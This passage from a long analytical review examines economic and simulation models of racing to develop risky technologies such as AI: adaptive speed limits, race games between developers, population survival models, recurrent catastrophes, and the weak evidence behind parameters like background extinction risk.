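The limit is 49% in this example. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 90%, but the payoffs in his proof lead to a plus sign.

Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which a government could notice and then curb. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe in this way. His argument applies to existential risk only if smaller accidents give warning of larger ones, and if people can still withdraw the technology after the warning.

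### A speed limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. Their earlier model, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), had only learning by doing. In the new model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and both scaling up and waiting may provide evidence about which it is. Evidence that comes with time may also change what earlier results mean.

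A regulator represents society and knows at most as much as the firm does. The firm agrees with society about which outcomes are good and bad, but it gains more from the good ones or suffers less from the bad ones, so it is more willing to take risks.

To see why the regulator might hold it back, suppose full use of the technology brings society 1 per period if it is beneficial and costs 3 if it is harmful, which has a probability of 20%. After one period, everybody finds out which it is. Over two periods without discounting, the choices score:

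| Policy | Society | Firm that bears half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up at once | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Wait one period, then scale up if the news is good | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Scaling up at once has a positive expected value for society, but waiting is worth twice as much. The firm prefers not to wait. If the regulator sets a limit of zero in the first period and lifts it if the news is good, society gets the full 0.8.

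This is a simple case of an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the level of the technology and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The firm may not exceed the cap and pays nothing for staying below it. The regulator bases the cap on what she would do if she controlled the technology herself, using only her own information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the firm privately knows and however strong its taste for gambling. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than she would by controlling the technology herself, and the cap achieves that result. If the firm chooses to stay below the cap, it has a reason to hold back that outweighs its taste for gambling, so society also gains from its restraint.

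The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives this guarantee and is time-consistent. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. She therefore doesn't need to commit to the adaptive speed limit in advance.

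Both theorems concern the form of regulation, not how strict it should be. If the evidence is reassuring, the best cap might let the firm go as fast as it likes. The model assumes a single firm, a perfectly enforced cap, and harm that continues from period to period without ending the game. The last assumption doesn't fit extinction, which would leave nobody to revise the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo report that the results still hold when safety work may turn a harmful technology into a beneficial one, with less success at larger scales.

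They also comment on the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. With hindsight they consider it premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. The absence of harm is fairly weak evidence by itself. In the example with a 20% chance of a coming disaster and an arrival rate of 10% a year, three years without a disaster lower the chance only to 15.6%. The knowledge gained from studying the new systems is a better argument, and it supports learning by doing.

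### When learning requires going faster

Some dangers may be impossible to study before the system exists. In that case, people learn little by waiting and face more background risk, so the prospect of better evidence favors speed. Bostrom's multiphase model favors speed partly for this reason.

Suppose the test for a fatal flaw requires a finished system, which developers could build in 5 years or in 20. If v is 0.5 and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the 15 extra years lower the expected score by about 1.5%. If nobody can do useful safety work without the finished system, the faster schedule is better. But the slower schedule is better if early research lowers the chance of a fatal flaw from 20% to just under 18%. At a background risk of 1% a year, the faster schedule is better even if early research eliminates the chance of a flaw.

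Building the system sooner also makes sense only if testing it is much safer than deploying it. If half of all fatal systems would cause a catastrophe during the test, the value of v above which testing beats immediate deployment rises from 0.11 to 0.22, and the value above which it is best to give up the technology without building it falls from 0.92 to about 0.85. A developer that hurries to build a system to study it gets no option value from the study unless the developer can still stop afterward, which competitors may make difficult.

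## Simulations with many agents

Competition makes it hard to stop because a developer that pauses may lose to one that doesn't. The ten-step simulation leaves this out, but models of a race include it by letting several developers choose their own speeds. Another group of models follows many separate civilisations, or many possible histories of one, and counts how many survive. (Figures without a source are again illustrations.)

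### Two developers and one prize

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes AI development as a race of many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer takes precautions and needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe developer skips them, saves their cost and moves s times as fast. If it always skips them, it has a probability p of suffering a disaster that wipes out its earnings but harms nobody else. Developers that finish together share the prize.

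The model scores each developer by its average earnings per round, so finishing early counts in its favor. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and W is 100, which makes the prize worth 100 a round to a safe winner. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster. Leaving out the small earnings during the race, a developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
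|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

Two safe developers split a payoff of 100, so each gets 50. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and earns 150 a round, but it avoids disaster only 40% of the time, so its expected payoff is 60. Two unsafe developers split the 150 and have the same 40% chance of avoiding disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 30.

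This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gets more from the unsafe choice whatever the rival does, so both choose it and get 30 each, although they would get 50 each if both were cautious.

The zero in the table rests on the assumption that a safe developer gets nothing from a race against an unsafe one, even if the unsafe one has a disaster. If the safe developer won the prize after such a disaster, caution against an unsafe rival would be worth 60% of 100, or 60, twice as much as racing.

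### What spreads and what is best

Han and colleagues don't assume that developers work out their best choice. They simulate a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and sometimes copy each other. A developer with average payoff f copies another with average payoff f′ with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f′ − f)))

With β at 0.01, as in most of the examples, a developer copies the strategy of another developer who earns 100 more about 73% of the time. If the two earn the same amount, the probability is 50%. Occasionally, a developer tries a random strategy instead. Strategies that earn more tend to spread, whether or not they are good for the group.

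There are three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Two thresholds for p describe the results when the prize is close and large. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe development tends to spread only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), the point where it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. For s = 1.5, this gives three ranges:

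| Risk of disaster | Better for developers as a group | What tends to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

At a risk of 75%, the simulated population spends 81% of its time with everyone using the always-unsafe strategy. At 90%, it spends almost no time in that state and splits its time evenly between the other two strategies. The middle range is wider when more than two teams compete in each race, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins.

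The two thresholds follow directly from the payoffs, without a simulation. The small benefit of conditional safety is harder to predict. A conditionally safe developer falls behind in the first round, and matching the rival's speed afterward never closes the gap.

The first range, where Han and colleagues warn against over-regulation, depends on their choice to measure payoffs as earnings per round. If developers cared about the total prize instead, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above zero, and safe development would spread at risks above 67%. The comparison also counts only the developers' own earnings, so it can't show that a 30% risk to the public is acceptable.

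When the prize is very distant, earnings during the race matter more, and Han and colleagues find that conditional safety works well. In their example without monitoring, always-safe development has the advantage over unsafe development only if p is above 64%, while conditional safety has it if p is above 25%. But their payoff formula makes the questionable assumption that a conditionally safe developer faces no risk of disaster when it copies an unsafe rival for almost the whole race, while the rival faces the full risk. If both faced the same risk, the threshold for conditional safety would be 50%.

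### When everyone shares the disaster

An existential catastrophe would kill the careful developer too. Suppose that the 60% risk in the payoff table is the chance of a single disaster that strikes both developers if either of them is unsafe, and that dying is worse than losing the race by 20 points. Every outcome with an unsafe developer then loses 60% of 20, or 12 points:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
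|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | −12 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 48 | 18 |

A developer that expects its rival to be cautious now prefers to be cautious too. If it expects its rival to race, it still races, because its own caution would not prevent the disaster. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Both developers do better under mutual caution, but each has to trust the other to be cautious.

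Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a shared disaster when developers can choose any degree of caution. Each developer picks a level x, where a higher x means fewer restrictions on its technology. Catastrophe strikes everyone if the highest x exceeds a threshold that nobody knows beforehand. Otherwise, developer i wins the contest with probability:

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + ... + x_N^α)

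The exponent α determines how much a small advantage matters. When α is 30, being 1% stronger than a single rival raises the odds from even to about 1.35 to 1.

A developer that is more cautious than its most reckless rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in equilibrium all developers choose the same x, and the developer that values winning most determines how low x can be. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium. There may also be safer equilibria, and Polborn focuses on the safest.

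In one of his examples, the risk rises in proportion to x, and winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. His formula gives these risks in the safest equilibrium:

| Developers | Risk of catastrophe, α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A lone developer would take no risk here, because it wins anyway. With two developers and α = 30, each accepts a 42% chance of catastrophe for a 50% chance of winning a prize that is small compared with the catastrophe.

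The most reckless developer sets the level of risk, which follows directly from the rules. Surprisingly, the risk is higher with two developers than with ten. With more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins, so each developer has less reason to drop its restrictions.

That result depends on having one threshold for everybody. Suppose each developer's technology had its own hidden threshold, and crossing any of them killed everyone. With α at 1, each developer would choose the same x as before, but every additional developer would bring another chance of disaster:

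| Developers | One shared threshold, α = 1 | Separate thresholds, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8.5% |

The shared threshold suits a question about physics, such as Polborn's example of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Separate thresholds seem better for AI systems that differ in design and could fail for different reasons.

An earlier model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes a different assumption about whose recklessness matters. As Polborn describes it, several teams race to build the first AI, and the race ends when one succeeds. Only the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster, so a reckless team that loses does no harm. The paper is mainly about how the teams' precautions depend on what they know about their own strength and their position in the race.

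### Rivals who watch each other

In Polborn's main model, everyone chooses once, at the same time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances by itself at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pausing doesn't remove this risk until safety has caught up.

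A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, they face no danger, but their profits grow at only g(α − β), which is (1 − g)(α − β) slower. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival still reduces its profit at the full rate β.

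Those two costs are the cutoffs in the main result. For one of their examples, where α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the possible outcomes for firms that start level with each other and with safety are:

| Hazard per unit of time | Can both race forever? | Can both pace forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
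| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

(These are equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race.)

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In an example where one firm has a small lead and its rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit if it slows down and 0.3448 times if it keeps racing.

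The first row is more worrying for everyone else, because the firms still prefer racing to pacing at constant hazards just below 0.5, where the chance of disaster in each unit of time is about 39%. The firms have no coordination problem, because the model includes only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took society's losses into account.

The cutoffs are fairly intuitive once you compare growth with danger. Less intuitively, faster safety progress favors pacing under the model's assumptions. It makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing, and the second effect is at least as strong. Even safety progress close to full speed doesn't rule out an equilibrium where both firms race.

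Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a system and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. With the example's discount rate of 3 and constant hazard of 0.6, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no more than about 0.09 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61. If the hazard is above 1, they can sustain pacing with any lag, because racing in secret is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

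### People and language models in the race

Real people may not play equilibrium strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had online participants play as companies in a two-player race. Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The leader at the end won 100 units. A player who won or tied could lose everything to a private setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

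With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who are always safe can expect about 59 units each, while two who are always unsafe can expect only 27. A player who is unsafe against one who is always safe can expect about 49, so a player who trusts the other to be safe should be safe too. Participants often chose the unsafe option anyway. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often they did so, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's main preregistered hypothesis. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate task did not predict their choices either.

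Participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice right after their opponent had made one. This was the clearest pattern, and it came from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, the effect of a player's position was statistically significant only when the analysis also took the player's first choice into account. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading such associations as causal. Each setback hurt only one player, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when their recklessness could kill everyone.

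*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a similar race between frontier language models, which adopted extreme policies and varied less than people did. Simulations that replace people with language models may therefore miss much of the variety in how people respond to a race.

### Tortoises and hares in the galaxy

The population models come largely from the search for extraterrestrial life, where researchers want to know how many civilisations survive long enough for others to detect them. *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence* (Forgan, 2008) simulated the Milky Way's stars, planets and life 100 times for each of three hypotheses. Each new technological civilisation goes through a dangerous "fledgling" phase averaging about 250,000 years, and if it survives, it is safe from self-destruction.

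Under his "tortoise and hare" hypothesis, civilisations that emerge quickly are more likely to destroy themselves. The probability is:

shortest possible time from first life to technology / time actually taken

A civilisation that took twice the minimum time has a 50% chance of destroying itself. Forgan uses this formula to estimate humanity's chance at around 80%.

In an average run, about 43,600 of 75,200 civilisations destroyed themselves. That is 58%, or 1.38 for every survivor, compared with about one under a hypothesis that fixed the probability at 50%. Forgan assumed that civilisations that emerge quickly are more likely to destroy themselves, so the simulation's only new result is the average of 58%, which depends on how long evolution takes on different planets.

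Slow civilisations would be overrepresented among the survivors for the same reason. If half of all civilisations had a 50% chance of self-destruction and the other half, which emerged faster, had an 80% chance, about 71% of the survivors would come from the slower half. This share follows from the assumed probabilities, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence for caution.

The hares in this model are the civilisations whose technological species took less time to evolve, on a scale of billions of years. They didn't choose a go-fast policy, either. Once they exist, the length of their dangerous phase follows the same distribution as everyone else's. To test a safe-and-slow policy, a modeller would have to let civilisations choose how quickly to develop and explain why that choice affects their risk.

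Results from many runs can also look more certain than they are. Forgan reports the average number of self-destroyed civilisations with a standard deviation of one. He warns that such figures are precise but not necessarily accurate, because they depend on the quality of the inputs.

### When many people can end civilisation

The physician John Sotos asks what happens when a dangerous technology spreads to many people. In Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, E is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P is the yearly probability that any one of them does so, deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, the probability of surviving y years is:

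(1 − P)^(E × y)

For small P, the hazard rate is E × P, and a civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving longer than about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

| People or groups able to end civilisation | Yearly probability for each | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,900 | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 700 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 39 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 700 years |

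The two in the first row are the leaders of the United States and Russia, who control the largest nuclear arsenals. The 180,000 in the third row is roughly the number of people who published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos uses such counts as a guide to how many people might be able to exploit a future weapon. He acknowledges that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms today, and no known technique would let one of them end civilisation. The third row is therefore a warning about what could happen if such a technique appeared, rather than a forecast.

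If the number of capable people, E, grows by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190. Technology could also lower E, because Sotos counts only attacks that defences can't stop. A go-fast policy that spread vaccines faster than weapons would therefore reduce the risk.

His most striking result is that after 80 times the median survival time, only one civilisation in 10^24 is left. He suggests this could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. But any model with a constant hazard gives the same result, whatever the danger, because half of the remaining civilisations die in each median period, and 80 halvings leave about one in 10^24.

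The result fails if civilisations differ. Sotos correctly notes that, for a given average, differences in P among the people in one civilisation make it less likely to survive, but differences between civilisations increase the share that survive. If all civilisations face a hazard of 0.1% a year, about one in 22,000 lasts 10,000 years. If half face 0.05% and half face 0.15%, about one in 300 does. If one civilisation in a million makes itself permanently safe, the share of survivors never falls below one in a million.

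The people in this model don't interact, so their number and their recklessness matter only through the product E × P. That makes the formula easy to use, but it leaves out deterrence, imitation and any response to a near-disaster. The race models are about these kinds of responses.

### Collapse, recovery and another dangerous period

Sotos and Forgan treat the end of a civilisation as final. But a disaster might destroy modern industry and leave enough survivors to rebuild, and their descendants would eventually face dangerous technologies again. Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, represents this as movement between seven states: extinction, preindustrial, industrial, current perils, future perils, multiplanetary and interstellar. Humanity is now in "current perils" and can never return to it after leaving. A civilisation that rebuilds after a collapse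 enters "future perils" once it has weapons that could cause another collapse. Reaching other star systems counts as lasting safety.

The post gives reasons a second dangerous period might differ from the first. The new civilisation would have at least one catastrophe to learn from, and perhaps some surviving technology. But it would lack most of the fossil fuels that powered the first industrial revolution, and it would have to get through its own nuclear crises before regaining today's level of technology.

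The calculators presented in *two tools for rethinking existential risk* let users estimate the chance that humanity reaches a secure interstellar future after any number of major catastrophes. A simplified version is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a civilisation in future perils has a probability a of reaching safety and a probability c of collapsing again, and otherwise goes extinct. After any collapse, it recovers with probability r. Its eventual chance of reaching safety, q, includes the chance of succeeding on a later attempt:

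q = a + c × r × q, which gives q = a / (1 − c × r)

If a is 40%, c is 50% and r is 90%, then q is about 73%. The possibility of trying again nearly doubles the chance of success from the 40% of a single attempt. Someone who has just survived a collapse has a 90% chance of recovering and then about a 73% chance of succeeding, or about 65% altogether.

These later chances can change which policy is better today. Suppose the go-fast policy has a 75% chance of reaching safety, a 15% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of collapse. The safe-and-slow policy has a 72% chance of reaching safety, a 5% chance of extinction and a 23% chance of collapse, because it spends longer exposed to dangers such as nuclear war. With r still at 90%, the eventual chances of reaching safety are:

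| Outlook in future perils | Chance of safety after a collapse | Go-fast | Safe-and-slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% safety, 20% collapse | 77% | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| 40% safety, 50% collapse | 65% | 81.5% | 87.1% |
| 10% safety, 60% collapse | 20% | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| No recovery from collapse | 0% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

The safe-and-slow policy is better if the chance of reaching safety after a collapse is above about 23%. A modeller who counted every collapse as an existential catastrophe would choose the go-fast policy, while one who counted only immediate extinction would choose the safe-and-slow policy, because they would be making different assumptions about how well survivors could rebuild.

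## Where the parameter values come from

A break-even value helps only someone who can tell which side of it the world is on. That takes evidence, and for most of the parameters in these models there is very little. (Calculations without a source are again illustrations.)

| Parameter | Kind of evidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk from nature | How long humans have already survived | Good upper limits |
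| Background risk from human-made dangers | Expert judgment, forecasts and a few decades of history | Poor |
| Risk per step or launch | Expert judgment and forecasts | Poor, because no comparable launch has happened |
| Safety progress rate | None; modellers pick a value or borrow one from another field | No measurement exists |
| Length of the risky period | Forecasts of AI progress, past breaks in economic history | Poor; values run from about 50 to 2,000 years |
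| Value after the risky period | Moral views, guesses about future population and income | No measurement is possible |
| Discount rate | Market interest rates, government guidance, ethical argument | Good for markets, disputed for lives; values run from 0.01% to 3.5% a year |
| Utility curvature | People's choices about saving, work and risk | Fair for ordinary changes in income, weak for enormous ones |

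### Natural risk

The best evidence concerns natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds the risk using humanity's record of survival, because a list of known dangers might leave some out. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. With a constant hazard rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be only 10%, and with a rate of 1 in 14,000 it would be less than one in a million.

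The figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, 1 in 870,000, is the least cautious of these limits. It is based on the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, and it excludes annual rates that would make the chance of surviving that long less than 10%. If the cutoff is one in a million instead of 10%, the same record gives a limit of 1 in 140,000. But even 1 in 14,000 a year is about 0.007%, about a twentieth of the 0.136% break-even rate in the two-policy example.

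A long survival record might just be luck, because only a species that has survived long enough to do science can examine its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If the extinction rate were very high, most of the few species that developed science would have done so unusually quickly, so they would see a short record. In the simplest model, this bias raises the most cautious limit on the extinction rate by no more than about 20%. The limit fails if science always takes nearly the same time to develop, around 195,000 years, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible.

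None of this limits the risk from human-made dangers, which have a much shorter record. The 10% standard, applied to eighty years with nuclear weapons, rules out only hazard rates above about 2.9% a year, which is 21 times the break-even rate.

### How 0.1% a year became a standard figure

The 0.1% figure in many of these models began as a discount rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism* explains that economists discount the future partly because humanity might be extinct by then, and that Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year.

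People then began citing the number as an estimate. In the forum thread *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a writer looking for a figure to quote describes it as an upper-bound modelling assumption, converts it to 9.5% a century and lists it beside the 19% from the 2008 conference survey. The writer's own answer is about 10%, or a range of 5–19%. That range also appeared in a 2018 magazine article, but the writer couldn't find the source of the 5%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner matched their simulation to Stern's figure, which they call "oft-cited". The use of the same number in several models is therefore no evidence that it is right.

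### What the forecasters were asked

The estimates for human-made dangers are judgments, and they depend heavily on the question asked. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) cites Ord for a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction over the coming century, but Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

The estimate of 1 in 6 per century also includes a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI. The total is about 0.18% a year, which is above the break-even rate in the two-policy example. Without AI, the risk is 1 in 15 per century, or about 0.07% a year, which is below the break-even rate. If AI is the technology that a policy would speed up or delay, its risk belongs in the steps. Counting it as background risk as well would wrongly favor the go-fast policy.

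For AI itself, these four estimates have all served as inputs to models or comparisons described earlier:

| Estimate | Probability of what |
|---|---|
| 5% | Human extinction from AI by 2100 (median in the 2008 survey) |
| 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI this century (Ord) |
| 50% | Existential catastrophe if somebody had built a superintelligent AI in 2022 (McAleese) |
| 75% | Catastrophe in an 18-month period of rapid progress at full speed (AI Futures Project, as used by Gan) |

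The first two figures allow for the possibility that nobody builds such a system, and for whatever safety work people do first. Only figures like the last two, which are conditional on the system being built, can serve as a launch risk. For instance, if Ord's 10% included a 50% chance that the technology never arrives, the risk given its arrival would be 20%.

For biological risk, a detailed source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It recruited 170 people, half of them experts and half "superforecasters", who had done well at predicting events over short periods. They debated the questions and revised their answers. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, treats the results as the best forecasts available. One question asked for the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population within five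 years. The median answers were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

A pandemic that killed 1% of people, or about 80 million, would still be very far from causing extinction. Clancy uses follow-up questions about deadlier pandemics to estimate the yearly risk of extinction once engineered viruses become a serious threat. The superforecasters' answers imply a risk of 0.00016%. Those of the biosecurity experts, of whom there were only 14, imply 0.023%, which is 143 times as high, even after the two groups had heard each other's arguments.

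Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right, for three reasons. First, forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Second, people who were pessimistic about one risk also seemed to be pessimistic about unrelated ones. The third of respondents most worried about AI put the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Third, in an older study, experts' middle estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one occurred.

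The first reason is about understanding other forecasters, not viruses. The second seems to me the strongest, but only as evidence of a shared bias. It can't show how large the bias is. The third is weak because the numbers are so small. Even if 2.75 attacks were the right expectation, there would be about a 24% chance of seeing one or none.

### Nobody has measured the safety progress rate

To measure how fast safety work lowers the risk of a launch, researchers would need to know that risk at two different dates, and they don't know it at even one. Every value in the models is an assumption, and the assumptions vary widely. Binder used 10% a year, GiveWell's example implies about 3.5%, and Bostrom tried values from zero to 99%. Clancy assumes that a year of better science would lower the death rate from engineered pandemics by 0.26%, his estimate of how much a year of science lowers ordinary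 mortality.

The choice largely determines the answer. With a launch risk of 20% today and a background risk of 0.1% a year, the launch rule for humanity's survival gives:

| Safety progress per year | Best wait | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | None | 80.0% |
| 1% | 79 years | 84.0% |
| 3% | 61 years | 91.1% |
| 10% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 50% | 9 years | 98.9% |

Clancy's figure is about pandemics, so the first row is not a forecast for AI. But no evidence rules out any of the other rows.

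Discount rates differ almost as widely, although the disagreement is mostly about ethics. The British government's standard rate was 3.5% a year in 2020, falling for effects more than 30 years away, according to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020). Ng (2016), in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, argues that future welfare should be discounted only for the chance that it never materialises, at a rate of 0.01% or less. In the two-policy example with a background risk of 0.1%, the slow policy scores higher at Ng's rate and the fast one at any rate above 0.036%.

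### Clancy's model of faster science

Clancy's report is an example of careful calibration when only some of the numbers are good. He asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm if it also lets small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. To answer this, he compares the present course with one in which science pauses for a year.

The pause delays the dangerous period by a year, but it also deprives people of a year of scientific benefits. Those benefits take about 74 years to arrive, because a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and the technology takes another 54 to reach an average person. Clancy uses data on patents, economic growth and life expectancy to estimate that a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25% and accounts for just over half of a year's normal gain in life expectancy.

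He explains the trade-off with a parent who cares about one child and one future grandchild. An extra year of danger brings a probability d that the child dies, in which case the grandchild is never born, so the parent expects to lose 2d lifetimes. The benefits reach only the grandchild, whose lifetime welfare rises by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. The break-even is therefore:

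d = (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 ≈ 0.19% a year

In the full model, the break-even extra yearly death risk is 0.155% if the population keeps growing steadily, and 0.132% in a more realistic version where health gains slow down. Clancy derives much lower risks from the forecasts, 0.0021% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385% from the experts'. Faster science is worth having even at the experts' figure, which is equivalent to an additional pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021 occurring every two and a half years.

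That calculation leaves out extinction, which Clancy handles with a separate term because it would also destroy everything after the dangerous period. His results imply that, on the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present welfare, while the extra year of danger carries a 1 in 625,000 chance of extinction. Pausing is therefore better if the future after the dangerous period is worth more than about 19,000 years of present welfare (11 days × 625,000).

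| Forecasts | Yearly extinction risk | Pausing is better if the future is worth more than (realistic health) | Same, with steady population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 years | 91,000 years |
| Experts | 0.023% | 95 years | 472 years |

Clancy also translates the realistic-health figures into discount rates. If incomes keep growing by 1% a year and the population stays constant, a future worth 95 years of present welfare corresponds to a discount rate of 1.4%, and one worth 19,000 years to 0.05%. Most people who think humanity has a future at all would pause science if they accepted the experts' figures, but they would need to be extremely patient to do so if they accepted the superforecasters'.

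The extinction forecasts matter most, since switching from one group's forecasts to the other's moves the threshold about 200-fold. The choice of health model moves it about fivefold. The well-documented inputs, such as the lag before science produces benefits, have little effect on the answer.

A less visible assumption can also reverse a result. Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. In his model this change also ends the biological danger, so the danger lasts 50 years on average. A programme that brings the danger forward adds one dangerous year, so it reduces the total risk of extinction only if it cuts the risk in all the other years by more than about one fiftieth, or 2%. Clancy puts the reduction from better science at only 0.26%.

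But the tournament answers imply that such a change has only a 0.05% to 0.7% chance of happening each year. If the annual chance is below about 0.26%, the danger lasts so long that the same small improvement is enough for faster, better science to lower the risk of extinction. Clancy chose 2% partly because he considered it the cautious assumption.

### Why an average can mislead

A modeller with several estimates may be tempted to average them and run the model once. In the two-policy example, a background risk of 0.136% a year gives a tie. Suppose instead that the risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.272%. The average is still 0.136%, but the policies no longer tie:

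| Background risk per year | Go-fast | Safe-and-slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7% | 90.4% |
| 0.136% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| 0.272% | 64.4% | 52.5% |
| Even chance of 0 or 0.272% | 69.1% | 71.5% |

The probability of survival falls less steeply as the background risk rises. For the slow policy, lowering the background risk from 0.136% to zero adds 21.5 percentage points, while raising it by the same amount subtracts 16.4. The fast policy is exposed to the risk for a quarter as long, so its survival curve is nearly straight over this range and the gain and loss are almost equal.

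Uncertainty about the risk per step can favor the fast policy. Suppose the background risk stays at 0.136%, and there is an even chance that every step is perfectly safe or that every step is twice as dangerous as assumed. The chance of survival is then 71.9% for the fast policy and 69.2% for the slow one. The fast policy gains more from this uncertainty because more of its risk comes from the steps.

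The error becomes very large over long periods. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calls this intuitively much too low, since nobody is sure that the rate is fixed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.11% and a 10% chance that it is 0.01%. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of surviving a century is still about 90.5%. But the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to about 1 in 27, almost all of it from the case where the rate is low.

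The opposite mistake is to use only the most credible forecast. Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right and the experts 25%. The expected extinction risk is then 36 times the superforecasters' figure, and the threshold for pausing falls from 19,000 years of present welfare to about 490. Clancy also sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and a 50% chance that faster science would help end the danger. Allowing for both raises the threshold to roughly 1,900 years, still a tenth of the figure based on the superforecasters alone.

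### Varying one value, several values and the equations

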